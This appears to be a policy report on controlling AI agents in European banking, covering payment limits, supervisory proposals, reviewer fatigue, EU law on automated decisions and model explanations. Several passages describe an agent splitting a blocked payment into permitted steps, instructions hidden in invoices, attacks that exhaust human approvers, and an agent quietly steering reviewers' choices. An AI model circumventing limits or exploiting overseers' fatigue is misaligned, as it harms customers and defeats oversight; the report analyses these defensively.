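The table reliably caps the loss. For each customer, the agent can send outsiders at most €50,000 a day without approval. If 2,000 customers use the agent and one fault affects them all, the loss could reach €100 million a day, so the bank also needs a limit across all its customers.

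### Who wants limits, and how far they would go

The most specific proposals come from industry bodies, which can't enforce them. One is the Euro Banking Association, an association of payments practitioners that shares its initials with the European Banking Authority but has no regulatory powers. Its press release of 10 June, *EBA report says agentic AI is poised to supercharge embedded finance* (2026), summarises a report by its working group of more than 70 experts from 14 countries. Embedded finance means financial services built into other companies' software. The working group assessed over 40 possible uses of agents and shortlisted five, including a "cashflow optimiser" that sounds much like the agent in the example.

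The group's five conditions for safe deployment include "explicitly bounded decision rights" and "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions. Human in command means staff keep meaningful oversight and the right to decide on critical actions. This is less strict than requiring a human in the loop, because routine payments could go out without anyone's approval. A bank would still have to decide which of its payments are critical.

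The EFR paper, from the same month, goes into more detail. For each use, a firm would record whether a person approves the agent's actions, monitors them or is not involved, and would define which actions are critical. The agent would have to pause for authorisation before doing anything sensitive or irreversible. A separate guard layer would review high-impact actions, and if that layer failed, the agent would stop, pass the matter to a person or continue with reduced powers. These are only proposals. The EFR was still asking its members for feedback before promoting them, and even the firms whose specialists wrote the paper do not have to follow them.

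Outside Europe, the Singapore government's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (January 2026) also recommends restricting agents' access to tools and data and setting checkpoints for human approval. The framework is voluntary and applies to all industries.

European supervisors have been more cautious. The AFM proposes that every agent able to submit, change, route or cancel orders should have a "sponsor-of-record", a person or company that answers for it. It also wants systems to remain controllable at all times, and supervisors to define clear accountability standards before firms deploy trading agents at scale. But it calls the study exploratory and presents its priorities as matters for debate. Its announcement, *Human involvement and clear responsibility crucial when deploying AI in capital markets* (2026), leaves firms to decide where they use the technology, what boundaries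 apply and how they intervene.

The FCA's Mills Review of July 2026 gives the fullest account of where general duties become hard to apply. It ranks uses of AI on five levels by what the person does. At the first three, the person still does the work or makes the decision. At level four, the person gives approval. At level five, the AI acts within set limits while the person monitors it. The cash-management agent belongs at this level. The review found that Britain's Senior Managers Regime works well up to level three and becomes harder to apply at level four. The regime reaches a "pressure point" at level five, because a manager may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

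Mills recommends minimum conditions for agents that act on behalf of consumers, including a verifiable mandate that sets out its scope, its limits and how the consumer can revoke it. The mandate resembles a decision-rights table, except that the customer grants the rights. He would develop such standards through Open Finance, a British programme for sharing customers' financial data, though he concedes that it may mature more slowly than the agents. He also concluded that the FCA should automate its own supervision to level four. Mills thinks the general framework is sound, but he wouldn't let the regulator's own agents act alone.

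The FCA's board and executives decide whether to adopt any of this. So far the FCA has preferred non-binding examples to rules. It published its collection of good practice and areas for improvement in October 2026 and updated it on 1 December. It drew the examples from supervision, contact with industry and its AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's support.

The industry was divided about how much guidance it wanted. TheCityUK, which represents British financial services, told the Mills Review that some members favoured non-binding scenarios, while others wanted further clarification only for clearly defined problems supported by evidence.

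### When many agents act together

A decision-rights table stops one agent from doing too much, but it doesn't help when thousands of agents do the same permitted thing at once. The AFM explains how this could happen in trading. If firms use similar models with the same data and similar goals, a shock will prompt similar orders. Those orders move the price, which the models treat as a new signal to trade in the same direction. The market can then fall sharply even if every firm stays within its limits.

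The AFM's example is from April 2025, when an account on X with just over 1,100 followers falsely claimed that President Trump was considering a 90-day pause on tariffs. Within minutes the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, went from a 4.7% loss to a 3.4% gain, and it fell back when the White House denied the story. The AFM attributes the swing to trading models that read the claim and reacted together. The episode shows how fast a false report can move a market, but it is weak evidence about AI agents because news outlets repeated the claim and human traders acted on it too, and the AFM doesn't separate their orders from the models'.

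Older automation provides better evidence for the basic mechanism. In August 2007, several hedge funds with similar quantitative strategies lost heavily within a few days as they sold the same shares. Their similar strategies and common need to sell were enough to cause these losses, without language models or agents in the present sense.

Mills applies the argument to savings. If enough consumers delegated their finances to agents, money could move continuously as each agent sought the best terms for its customer, which could in theory change how banks price their products. With the cash-management agent, the worry would be that thousands of such agents might move their customers' deposits out of one bank on the same rumour, faster than people could in a bank run. Weistroffer (2026) takes up the wider subject for the ECB in *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial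 industry*, treating the spread of AI as a matter for the stability of the whole system, including the real economy.

The claim that AI agents will behave this way is still conjecture. The AFM says fully autonomous trading by agents is not widespread and calls its own scenarios hypothetical. According to The Full FX's *AI in Markets*, the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, found that AI in trading doesn't currently operate autonomously and that existing controls manage many of the risks well.

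In *AI Agents in Financial Markets*, Gong (2026) built a stylised model in which the risk to the financial system depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on how they are distributed, connected and governed. Its variables include how much the agents differ, how closely their trading is linked, and how much supervisors can see. Gong tested only one small part of the model on public data and says the test doesn't validate the model. In the near term, Gong expects "bounded autonomy", with agents working under supervision or within tight constraints.

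The remedies would also differ from those for a single agent. The EFR suggests slowing down agents that can move markets, randomising their timing and using a greater variety of models. The AFM wants stress tests for synchronised reactions, and asks whether authorities need further powers to deal with market disruption caused by interactions between models. Uniform limits could make matters worse. If every firm copied the threshold in a supervisor's example, all their agents would stop trading at the same moment, leaving sellers without buyers. This is a reason for supervisors to require limits without prescribing the numbers.

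### Cost, arbitrary numbers and split payments

Limits cost money to build and operate. The Euro Banking Association, which is enthusiastic about agents, warns of "substantial modernisation efforts". A bank with old systems may have no way to check an agent's payments against a table of limits in real time. Human checkpoints add a running cost. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments a day and 2% of them reach a limit. Staff then have to review 200 payments a day, which takes ten hours at three minutes each. If the bank sets the limits much lower, the reviews may take as much staff time as the agent saves.

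The cost objection is strongest for small firms and for agents that do little harm. It is weaker for payments, because corporate banking systems already have limits for each user and often require a second signature. A firm can also keep the table short by giving the agent fewer powers, since an agent that only reads account balances needs just one row.

A second objection is that the numbers are arbitrary. Nobody can show that €20,000 is right and €25,000 is wrong, and a neat table may give directors more confidence than it deserves. The EFR admits that the likelihood and impact of agents' risks are hard to assess at this stage. But a bank can set a cap without knowing how often an agent fails. It only has to decide how much it and its customer can afford to lose, which is how banks set card limits.

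That answer doesn't work for actions without an amount, such as changing a customer's address or closing a complaint. Mills expects firms to automate more where a task is routine and easy to reverse, and to apply stronger controls where an action matters to the customer. A table can use the same test, perhaps with a cap on the number of records an agent may change in an hour. These limits will be cruder than those on payments.

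The hardest objection to answer is that an agent can split a forbidden task into permitted steps, even without bad intent. If its goal is to get a €60,000 invoice paid and the software refuses, an obvious next step is to try three payments of €20,000. If the wrong account belongs to one of the customer's approved suppliers, the limits in the table above would allow the first two payments and stop only the third, which would exceed the daily total. The customer would lose €40,000. An additional cap for each invoice would stop the first payment, but only if the bank had thought to set one in advance.

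Combinations of different kinds of steps are harder to catch. An agent might change a supplier's account number in one system and pay that supplier from another, and each step would look routine. The table prevents this only because its last row keeps the agent away from the payee list. The EFR recommends using fixed rules or a restricted AI model to check an agent's whole plan before the agent carries out any step that changes something. Fixed rules catch only the combinations that somebody foresaw. A model may recognise new ones, but an attacker might fool it too. The objection therefore holds in part, and a bank shouldn't treat its table as proof that larger losses are impossible. The bank would still be worse off without the table, since the agent could then send the €60,000 in one payment.

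### Where the two views agree

The FCA supports parts of both views. Its chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters in December 2025 that agents bring new risks, mainly because they can act so fast, but that the FCA would hold bosses responsible under its existing rules. Mills describes strain on the framework at the highest levels of autonomy but concludes that it "remains fit for purpose", and no firm that responded to him wanted the accountability model to change. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *Report issued by the Mills Review*, expects the Senior Managers Regime and the Consumer Duty to stay as they are, with clarification of how they apply to autonomous AI. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* also backs the regulators' technology-neutral approach over new regimes for AI.

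Supporters of specific limits accept most of this. The AFM insists that firms remain fully accountable however complex their systems are, and the industry bodies want agents to fit into existing risk management. None of them proposes making an agent responsible instead of the firm.

The remaining disagreement is about a bank with good general governance whose agent has made no mistakes but has no written limits on what it can do. On the technology-neutral view, a supervisor who objects has to argue that the bank's risk management is unsound, whereas on the other view the missing limits are themselves a fault and reason enough to object.

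Supervisors could close much of this gap without new legislation. DORA already requires firms to restrict access to what approved tasks need. The ECB or a national authority could publish a supervisory expectation that firms document this restriction in a decision-rights table for any system that can move money without human approval. Supporters of technology-neutral rules would have little reason to object, because the expectation would depend on what a system can do, whatever technology it uses. The expectation would not address the risk of thousands of agents reacting to the same rumour, because no bank can see or limit what other banks' agents do.

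## The view that human approval gives little control

A table of limits would have held the €60,000 payment until the customer's finance director approved it. On a third view, her approval would have given less protection than it seems, because a person who approves many machine proposals soon approves them without judging them. Supporters of this view still want people to set the limits. For individual payments, they would rather rely on limits enforced by software, checks independent of both the agent and the approver, and evidence that these controls catch errors.

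The argument comes mostly from researchers who study how people work with machines, and few of them would abolish human approval. The argument matters in finance because many proposals for agents rely on approval. Even the industry bodies that want fixed limits want a person to decide on critical actions.

### How approving wears out the approver

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) sum up the argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". Mitchell and Ghosh work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Passi works at the research institute Data & Society. Their position paper draws on other people's studies and reports no new experiments.

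An agent produces plans, tool calls and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them. The person overseeing it is often also its user and wants the task finished. Overseers get many approval requests, almost all of them harmless, and learn to click through them, a habit researchers call approval fatigue. People make routine decisions quickly, by rules of thumb, and don't easily switch to careful analysis halfway through a task.

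The overseer also no longer does the work herself, so she gradually loses the knowledge she needs to recognise a bad proposal. A finance director who hasn't matched an invoice to a supplier for two years may not notice that a supplier's account number has changed.

Mitchell and colleagues add a risk specific to AI. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and evaluate agents by how users respond. If tired people approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training may favour agents that write such summaries. The paper does not show that this has happened.

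The core of the argument dates from 1983, when the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation", mainly in industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when something unusual happens. By then, the operator is out of practice and may not know what state the plant is in. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested people on simulated flight tasks. Participants missed more failures of an automated system when its reliability had been constant than when it had varied. This happened only when they had other tasks to do at the same time, as finance directors normally do.

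Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. The second is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but argue that tired people don't read explanations closely and that a fluent explanation can increase trust in a wrong action. The third is that better-trained agents will need less oversight. They answer that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents and that laws require oversight now.

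The reply about adaptation is the least convincing because it rests partly on programmers' accounts of their own boredom and on a study of brain activity during essay writing, a task very different from approving payments.

The paper also recommends improving oversight rather than reducing it. A reviewer could record her own view before she sees the agent's. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate staff between tasks, and make sure nobody approves an action she benefits from. Mitchell and colleagues point out that breaks, rotation, audits and planted errors keep working even when the overseer's judgement has slipped. This is close to saying that control shouldn't depend on anyone's attention at the moment of approval.

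### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act doesn't require a person to approve each action, even for most high-risk systems. Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

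- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system with a button or a similar procedure.

The legislators evidently knew the research, since the text mentions automation bias. But a reviewer who knows about the bias can still be affected by it, and Mitchell and colleagues expect several of the listed abilities to fade as people use AI systems.

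Under Article 26 of the AI Act, the deployer, usually the bank, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. That support should presumably include enough time, so a bank that sends hundreds of proposals a day to one employee would have trouble showing that it complies. The bank must also monitor the system, but it meets this duty by following the internal governance rules in financial law, which are technology-neutral.

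The legislators explicitly required individual approval where they wanted it, as with systems that identify people remotely by their biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. The Act has no similar rule for credit or insurance. It also sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch, and no maximum number of cases per reviewer. Once the high-risk duties start in December 2027, a bank could have trained reviewers with full authority who still miss most errors, and nothing in Article 14 would reveal this.

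### When a score is already the decision

Data protection law already gives firms a reason to put a person at the end of an automated process. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's own example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

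A lender could try to avoid the rules on automated decisions by having an employee click "approve" after the software has decided. European data protection authorities ruled this out, at least on paper, in guidelines in 2018. They said that human involvement must be meaningful and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, uses personal data to calculate the probability that someone will repay. A lender refused an applicant a loan after receiving the bureau's score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA for information about it. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that lenders made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to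 enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in legal protection, because the bureau would be outside Article 22 and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

A person may review a loan application only after two automated steps. HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, describes how banks feed a credit bureau's score into their own "traffic light" model, which calculates the risk of default. An employee who then approves every application marked green and refuses every one marked red adds very little control.

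The Court ruled on a score that one company passes to another. When a bank's agent proposes a lower credit limit and an employee approves it, the bank is responsible for both steps, and the question is whether the employee really decides. The judgment suggests that courts will look at what happens in practice rather than at who gave the final approval. A high approval rate alone doesn't show that the employee is merely deferring to the agent, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of the proposals from an agent that is right 99% of the time.

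Article 22 protects only individuals, so it would not have helped the company that lost €60,000. A sole trader could rely on it if an agent cut her credit line. The person reviewing her case would work under better conditions than someone approving a queue of proposals, because there are few contested cases and the customer has said what she thinks is wrong. The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, gives borrowers a similar right to human intervention.

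The Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that delayed the high-risk duties, did not change Article 22. In November 2025, the Commission proposed changing it in a separate omnibus bill, which needs the agreement of the Parliament and the Council. The new wording would list the cases in which firms may take fully automated decisions, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also make clear that a firm can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have taken the decision. The change would weaken the formal right, but it would also give lenders less reason to employ people who approve decisions in name only.

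### What reviewers do when agents ask for approval

The best evidence of habitual approval in real work comes from software development. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracks 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents, across 11,429 reviews. Between the first and last tenth of their experience, reviewers' approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Improvement in the agents doesn't easily explain this, because approval rose with each reviewer's experience rather than with the date. The changes didn't get smaller either, and approval of human-written code fell in the same projects. But the higher approval rate doesn't prove that more errors got through, because some reviewers may have learned which kinds of change they could safely trust.

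Many users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents working on users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. Some reports had both problems. Bank staff also click past warnings, as a trader at Citigroup did in 2022. A payment screen that asks a finance director to "execute batch 4471" would likewise not show her what her approval would do.

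Companies that sell agents acknowledge the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity name approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. It also cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks meant to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. A fraudster could, for example, trigger fifty trivial approval requests before the fraudulent one.

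Reviewers who pay attention also miss errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, which lists the agent's steps, people missed small errors with large effects. With a new display that showed what the task required and what the agent had assumed, people found errors faster and were more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. This is a problem for a bank because managers may take the reviewers' confidence as evidence that the control works.

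*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar result from a controlled study in which 36 participants oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible symptom, because they had run generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. A finance director who confirms that the invoice is real and the amount matches has also run generic checks, and a payment to the wrong account would pass both.

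Those studies contained an error to find. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a study by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, looked instead at choices with no single right answer. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, analysed data with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to expand or end a programme. For four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made an honest case for that option to participants, who didn't know about the coin flip.

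On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Those who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch if the agent favoured the other side. When justifying their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and could have been due to chance.

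Both options in this study were defensible, so nobody made a mistake by agreeing with the agent. The agent had also been told to argue for one side, and participants did only one task, in a field they didn't know. The result therefore gives little evidence of whether a reviewer would spot a wrong account number. It is more relevant to borderline credit decisions, where an agent's consistent lean could become the bank's lending policy without anyone choosing it. It also means that an approver's written reasons are weak evidence that she reached her own view.

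### Reviewers who overrule the machine

Reviewers don't always follow the AI's recommendation. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report the largest experiment discussed here and the closest to European banking. Most of them work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. In summer 2023, they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose twelve times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

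The applicants were 528 real people who had earlier done timed addition and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. Professionals earned more if they picked people who had done many sums or repaid a lot. Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" AI that used both. The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

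Participants were equally likely to follow the fair AI or the generic one. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, but the advice still affected their choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference but not the nationality bias. The generic AI, which favoured men and Germans, pushed choices against women and Italians despite the warning.

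Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than automation bias. That counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which people approve whatever the AI recommends. But it gives little support to human approval, because participants overruled the AI partly to suit their own preferences, and most would have earned more by always following it. The AI had an unfair advantage, since it was trained on the same applicants that the professionals were judging. EU Policy Lab (2025), writing for the Commission, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

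The two experiments may have had opposite results because participants learned the AI's opinion at different stages. In the Joint Research Centre study, participants stated their own preferences before they saw the AI's grades. In the Anthropic study, the agent usually gave its opinion before participants had taken a position, and argued for it in conversation. If the timing matters, asking reviewers to commit to a view first would make them more independent, but they could still be wrong.

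### Where a person and a machine did better together

The clearest success comes from computer security. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) tested a Microsoft agent that sorts emails reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). Analysts who worked with the agent were 77% more accurate in their verdicts than a control group and found up to 6.5 times as many genuine attacks per minute of work. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent, so an independent replication would be useful.

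The conditions were favourable because a reported email either is an attack or isn't, and an analyst can check the agent's explanation against the email itself. The agent also put the most urgent cases first. Bono found that this ordering and the explanations both contributed significantly to the gain in efficiency. In the study of the computer-operating agent, by contrast, people had to follow a long series of steps, and their idea of a correct answer sometimes changed along the way.

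The trial tested an agent that helps people judge emails, not people who approve an agent's actions. The trial supports giving a payment reviewer her own AI tool, which could compare each account number with the supplier's history and list mismatches first. That tool should be separate from the agent that proposes the payments, because otherwise one instruction hidden in an invoice could mislead both.

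### Four hundred proposals a day

Suppose the cash-management agent sends 400 payments a day to one reviewer, and 1% of them are wrong. That makes four errors a day. If the reviewer catches 30% of them, 2.8 get through:

400 × 0.01 × (1 − 0.30) = 2.8

The catch rate is an assumption, but a low rate is plausible at this volume. Spending three minutes on each payment would take 20 hours, while an eight-hour day without breaks gives her 72 seconds for each.

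The bank could instead ask her to review only the 20 largest payments, which takes an hour. Suppose she now catches 90% of the errors she sees. The 20 payments contain 0.2 errors a day on average, so she stops 0.18 and about 3.8 get through. More errors get through than before, but the bank may lose less money. The table assumes that the 20 largest payments average €100,000, the other 380 average €1,000, and errors are equally likely at any size.

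| | Review all 400 | Review the 20 largest |
|---|---|---|
| Time at three minutes each | 20 hours | 1 hour |
| Assumed catch rate | 30% | 90% |
| Errors that get through per day | 2.8 | 3.8 |
| Money sent wrongly per day, on average | €16,660 | €5,800 |

The saving depends on the reviewer catching a larger share of errors when she has fewer payments to check. If she still caught only 30%, the bank would misdirect €17,800 a day, slightly more than under full review. She has to catch about 36% of the errors in the large payments for the change to save money. The saving also depends on a few payments making up most of the money. If all 400 were the same size, reviewing 20 of them would stop only 4.5% of the misdirected money, compared with 30% under full review.

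*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the general argument that having a person review only some of an agent's actions is safer than having them review all of them, because each request uses up some attention. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets three hundred and approves a malicious action near the end. Which cases people review also matters. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2% of one system's work to reach 76% reliability, but 29.6% of the other's.

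The 380 smaller payments still need a control, especially since a fraudster who learns the threshold will send invoices just below it. A decision-rights table could require software to compare account numbers and cap the daily total. If the software stopped half of the errors among the small payments, about 1.9 errors a day would get through in total, fewer than under full review, with one hour of human work instead of 20. This is the strongest practical argument for the third view, though a person would still review the largest payments.

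### Measuring what reviewers catch

A bank can measure its reviewers' catch rate by mixing wrong proposals with real ones and counting how many the reviewers stop, while software blocks any planted payment that a reviewer approves. It can't calculate this rate from ordinary records, because they don't show the errors that nobody noticed. Airports test baggage screeners in the same way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of real bags. If a bank planted two errors a day for 100 working days and reviewers caught 60 of the 200, it could estimate their catch rate at 30%, give or take about six percentage points.

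*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "oversight saturation", in which agents produce more than people can review and approval becomes a reflex. This can happen unnoticed long before a failure gets through, so a clean record is weak evidence that reviewers are still checking what they approve. A bank that waits for a real failure may therefore test its reviewers too late.

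If planted errors are too obvious, or so frequent that reviewers come to expect them, the catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that staff may work to improve the measure rather than their judgement. A bank should also count the good payments that reviewers refuse, since a reviewer who refuses every payment has a perfect catch rate.

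Researchers have designed experiments that a bank could adapt. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers make 960 decisions on both unsafe and legitimate requests, using four different screens. Two of the screens showed the same facts arranged differently, so any difference in results between those two comes from the arrangement. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compares approval with limits more directly. Over 18 actions in a simulated day, some participants approved each action, others let the assistant ask only when it was unsure, and others set standing rules beforehand. A 15-minute session can't show what happens after months of approving payments, so a bank would have to run its own test for much longer.

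Supervisors could ask for the results, and publishing them without naming banks would let outsiders compare workloads and methods. If reviewers at several banks still stopped 90% of planted errors after six months at their normal workload, most of the case against human approval of payments would fail. If they stopped only 30%, a bank could keep the approval step, but it would have to set its limits assuming that reviewers would miss most errors.

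## What must be explained, and whether the explanation is true

A person reviewing a payment needs to know why the agent proposed it, and a customer disputing one needs to know why it was made. An explanation helps them only if it is true and they can understand it. European lawmakers and supervisors have concentrated on clarity. With language models, false explanations are probably the harder problem, because these models can write a plausible reason for almost anything they do.

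### A score, a chain of steps and a permission

Suppose a bank's credit model predicts that a sole trader has a 16% chance of defaulting, against 10% for the average customer. An AI agent reads this score and some of her recent invoices, then lowers her credit limit from €25,000 to €10,000. A committee at the bank decided a year earlier that the agent could do this without human approval. The bank may have to explain the score, the agent's steps and the committee's decision, and a good explanation of one doesn't explain the others.

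| What needs explaining | Who needs it, and why | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| The score of 16% | The customer, to correct or contest it; the risk manager, to look for errors and bias | Which data counted, in which direction and how much |
| The agent's steps | The customer, to dispute the result; the auditor, to check that the agent stayed within its limits | What the agent read, which tools it used, in what order, and which permission covered each action |
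| The decision to let the agent act | The board, which answers for it; the supervisor, who may challenge it | The tests, the limits, the losses the bank expects, and who approved the arrangement |

Much of what must be explained has little to do with how a model works internally. According to Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, once an agent can start a transaction, market participants need to know who authorised it, what mandate limited the agent, which counterparty it chose, whether the service was delivered, and how to reconstruct the action. Good records can provide all of this information. The committee's decision should be the easiest to explain because people made it and could have written down their reasons, so a bank has no technical excuse for failing to explain it.

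### Dividing a score among its inputs

Some scoring models, such as small decision trees, can be explained without a special method because anyone can follow the branches from an applicant's data to the result. Nobody can do this for a model with hundreds of inputs that affect one another, so analysts change the inputs and observe how the output changes. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, describes the main techniques. One of the most widely used is SHAP, which relies on a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its partners. In credit scoring, SHAP uses the formula to divide the gap between an applicant's prediction and the average prediction among the pieces of data about her.

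Suppose the sole trader's model uses only income and debt.

| What the model knows about her | Predicted default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Income only | 6% |
| Debt only | 22% |
| Income and debt | 16% |

The effect of income depends on when the model learns it. If income comes first, the prediction falls from 10% to 6%, a change of −4 points. If the model already knows her debt, income lowers the prediction from 22% to 16%, a change of −6. Debt raises the prediction by 12 points if it comes first and by 10 if it comes second. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

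Income: (−4 − 6) / 2 = −5 points

Debt: (12 + 10) / 2 = +11 points

Together they make +6, which is exactly the rise from 10% to 16%. For any number of inputs n, the contribution of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

Here S is a group of inputs that leaves out i, |S| is the number of inputs in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction from those inputs alone. The sum runs over all such groups. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Twenty inputs can form more than a million groups, so software usually estimates the result or uses a shortcut that suits the type of model.

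The contributions always add up, which can make them look more certain than they are. A model that needs both income and debt can't run on income alone, so the software fills in debts from other customers and averages the predictions. If it picks the debts at random, it may combine a €15,000 income with a €900,000 debt, a case that probably wasn't in the model's training data. Two analysts who fill the gaps differently can get different contributions from the same model for the same customer.

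Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list further weaknesses. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, there is no accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and researchers have shown that people can manipulate a model so that its explanations mislead.

The figures also don't show how much the prediction would change if the customer acted on them. Debt contributed 11 points relative to the average customer, but paying it off might lower the prediction by more or less than that. She may learn more from a counterfactual, which states what would have changed the result. For example, the bank could tell her that it would have kept her limit at €25,000 if she had owed €3,000 less.

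### Why this does not carry over to an agent

A scoring model gets the same list of inputs for every customer, whereas an agent decides what to read. Suppose analysts want to know how much one invoice contributed to the misdirected €60,000 payment. If they remove the invoice and rerun the agent, it may search an old email for the account number or ask the customer, and everything it does afterwards may differ. The difference between the two runs then reflects these other steps as well as the missing invoice.

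The result isn't a number either, although analysts could estimate the probability that the agent pays the wrong account. Because a language model's output is partly random, they would have to run every combination of documents many times. With 20 documents and 50 runs per combination, fully explaining one payment would take over 52 million runs. Sampling would reduce that number, but it wouldn't help with documents that make sense only together, such as an invoice and an email saying that the account number on it is new.

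Taking something away and trying again is still useful. A bank could rerun the task in a copy of its systems where no real money moves. If the agent chose the wrong account in 47 of 50 runs with the invoice and in none of 50 without it, the invoice almost certainly caused the error. The bank would then know what to block, though not why the agent relied on the invoice.

### What a customer can demand

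The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people can't challenge an unfair or mistaken decision if they don't know why a firm made it, and that firms then risk operating without adequate scrutiny. The GDPR already gives individuals a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. Since the SCHUFA judgment, such decisions can include a credit score that a lender draws strongly on.

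The leading case on what counts as meaningful is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It began when a phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her, by automated means, as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency gave her a score that showed very good credit standing and told her it had weighted certain social and demographic data equally.

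An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not enough. The agency added nothing, the City of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the customer went back to court. That court appointed an expert, who thought the customer should get the formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after her own. With these, she could have checked whether the explanation was true.

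The Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a firm must explain to a person "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, concisely and in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, though a counterfactual may be enough. The complexity of the firm's system does not excuse it from this duty.

For AI agents, the important words are "actually applied". If the real assessment differed from the one the customer saw, the agency had to explain how it arrived at the real one. The bank might answer the sole trader by forwarding the agent's own written reason for cutting her limit. If that reason doesn't match what led to the cut, then even a clear letter probably doesn't meet the standard.

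The customer may have no way to find out whether the explanation is true. A firm that wants to withhold trade secrets or other people's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much she may see. This is a sensible compromise, but it relies on the authority or court having the time and skill to check a model. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The customer in that case waited more than five years after the first ruling to learn what explanation the agency owed her.

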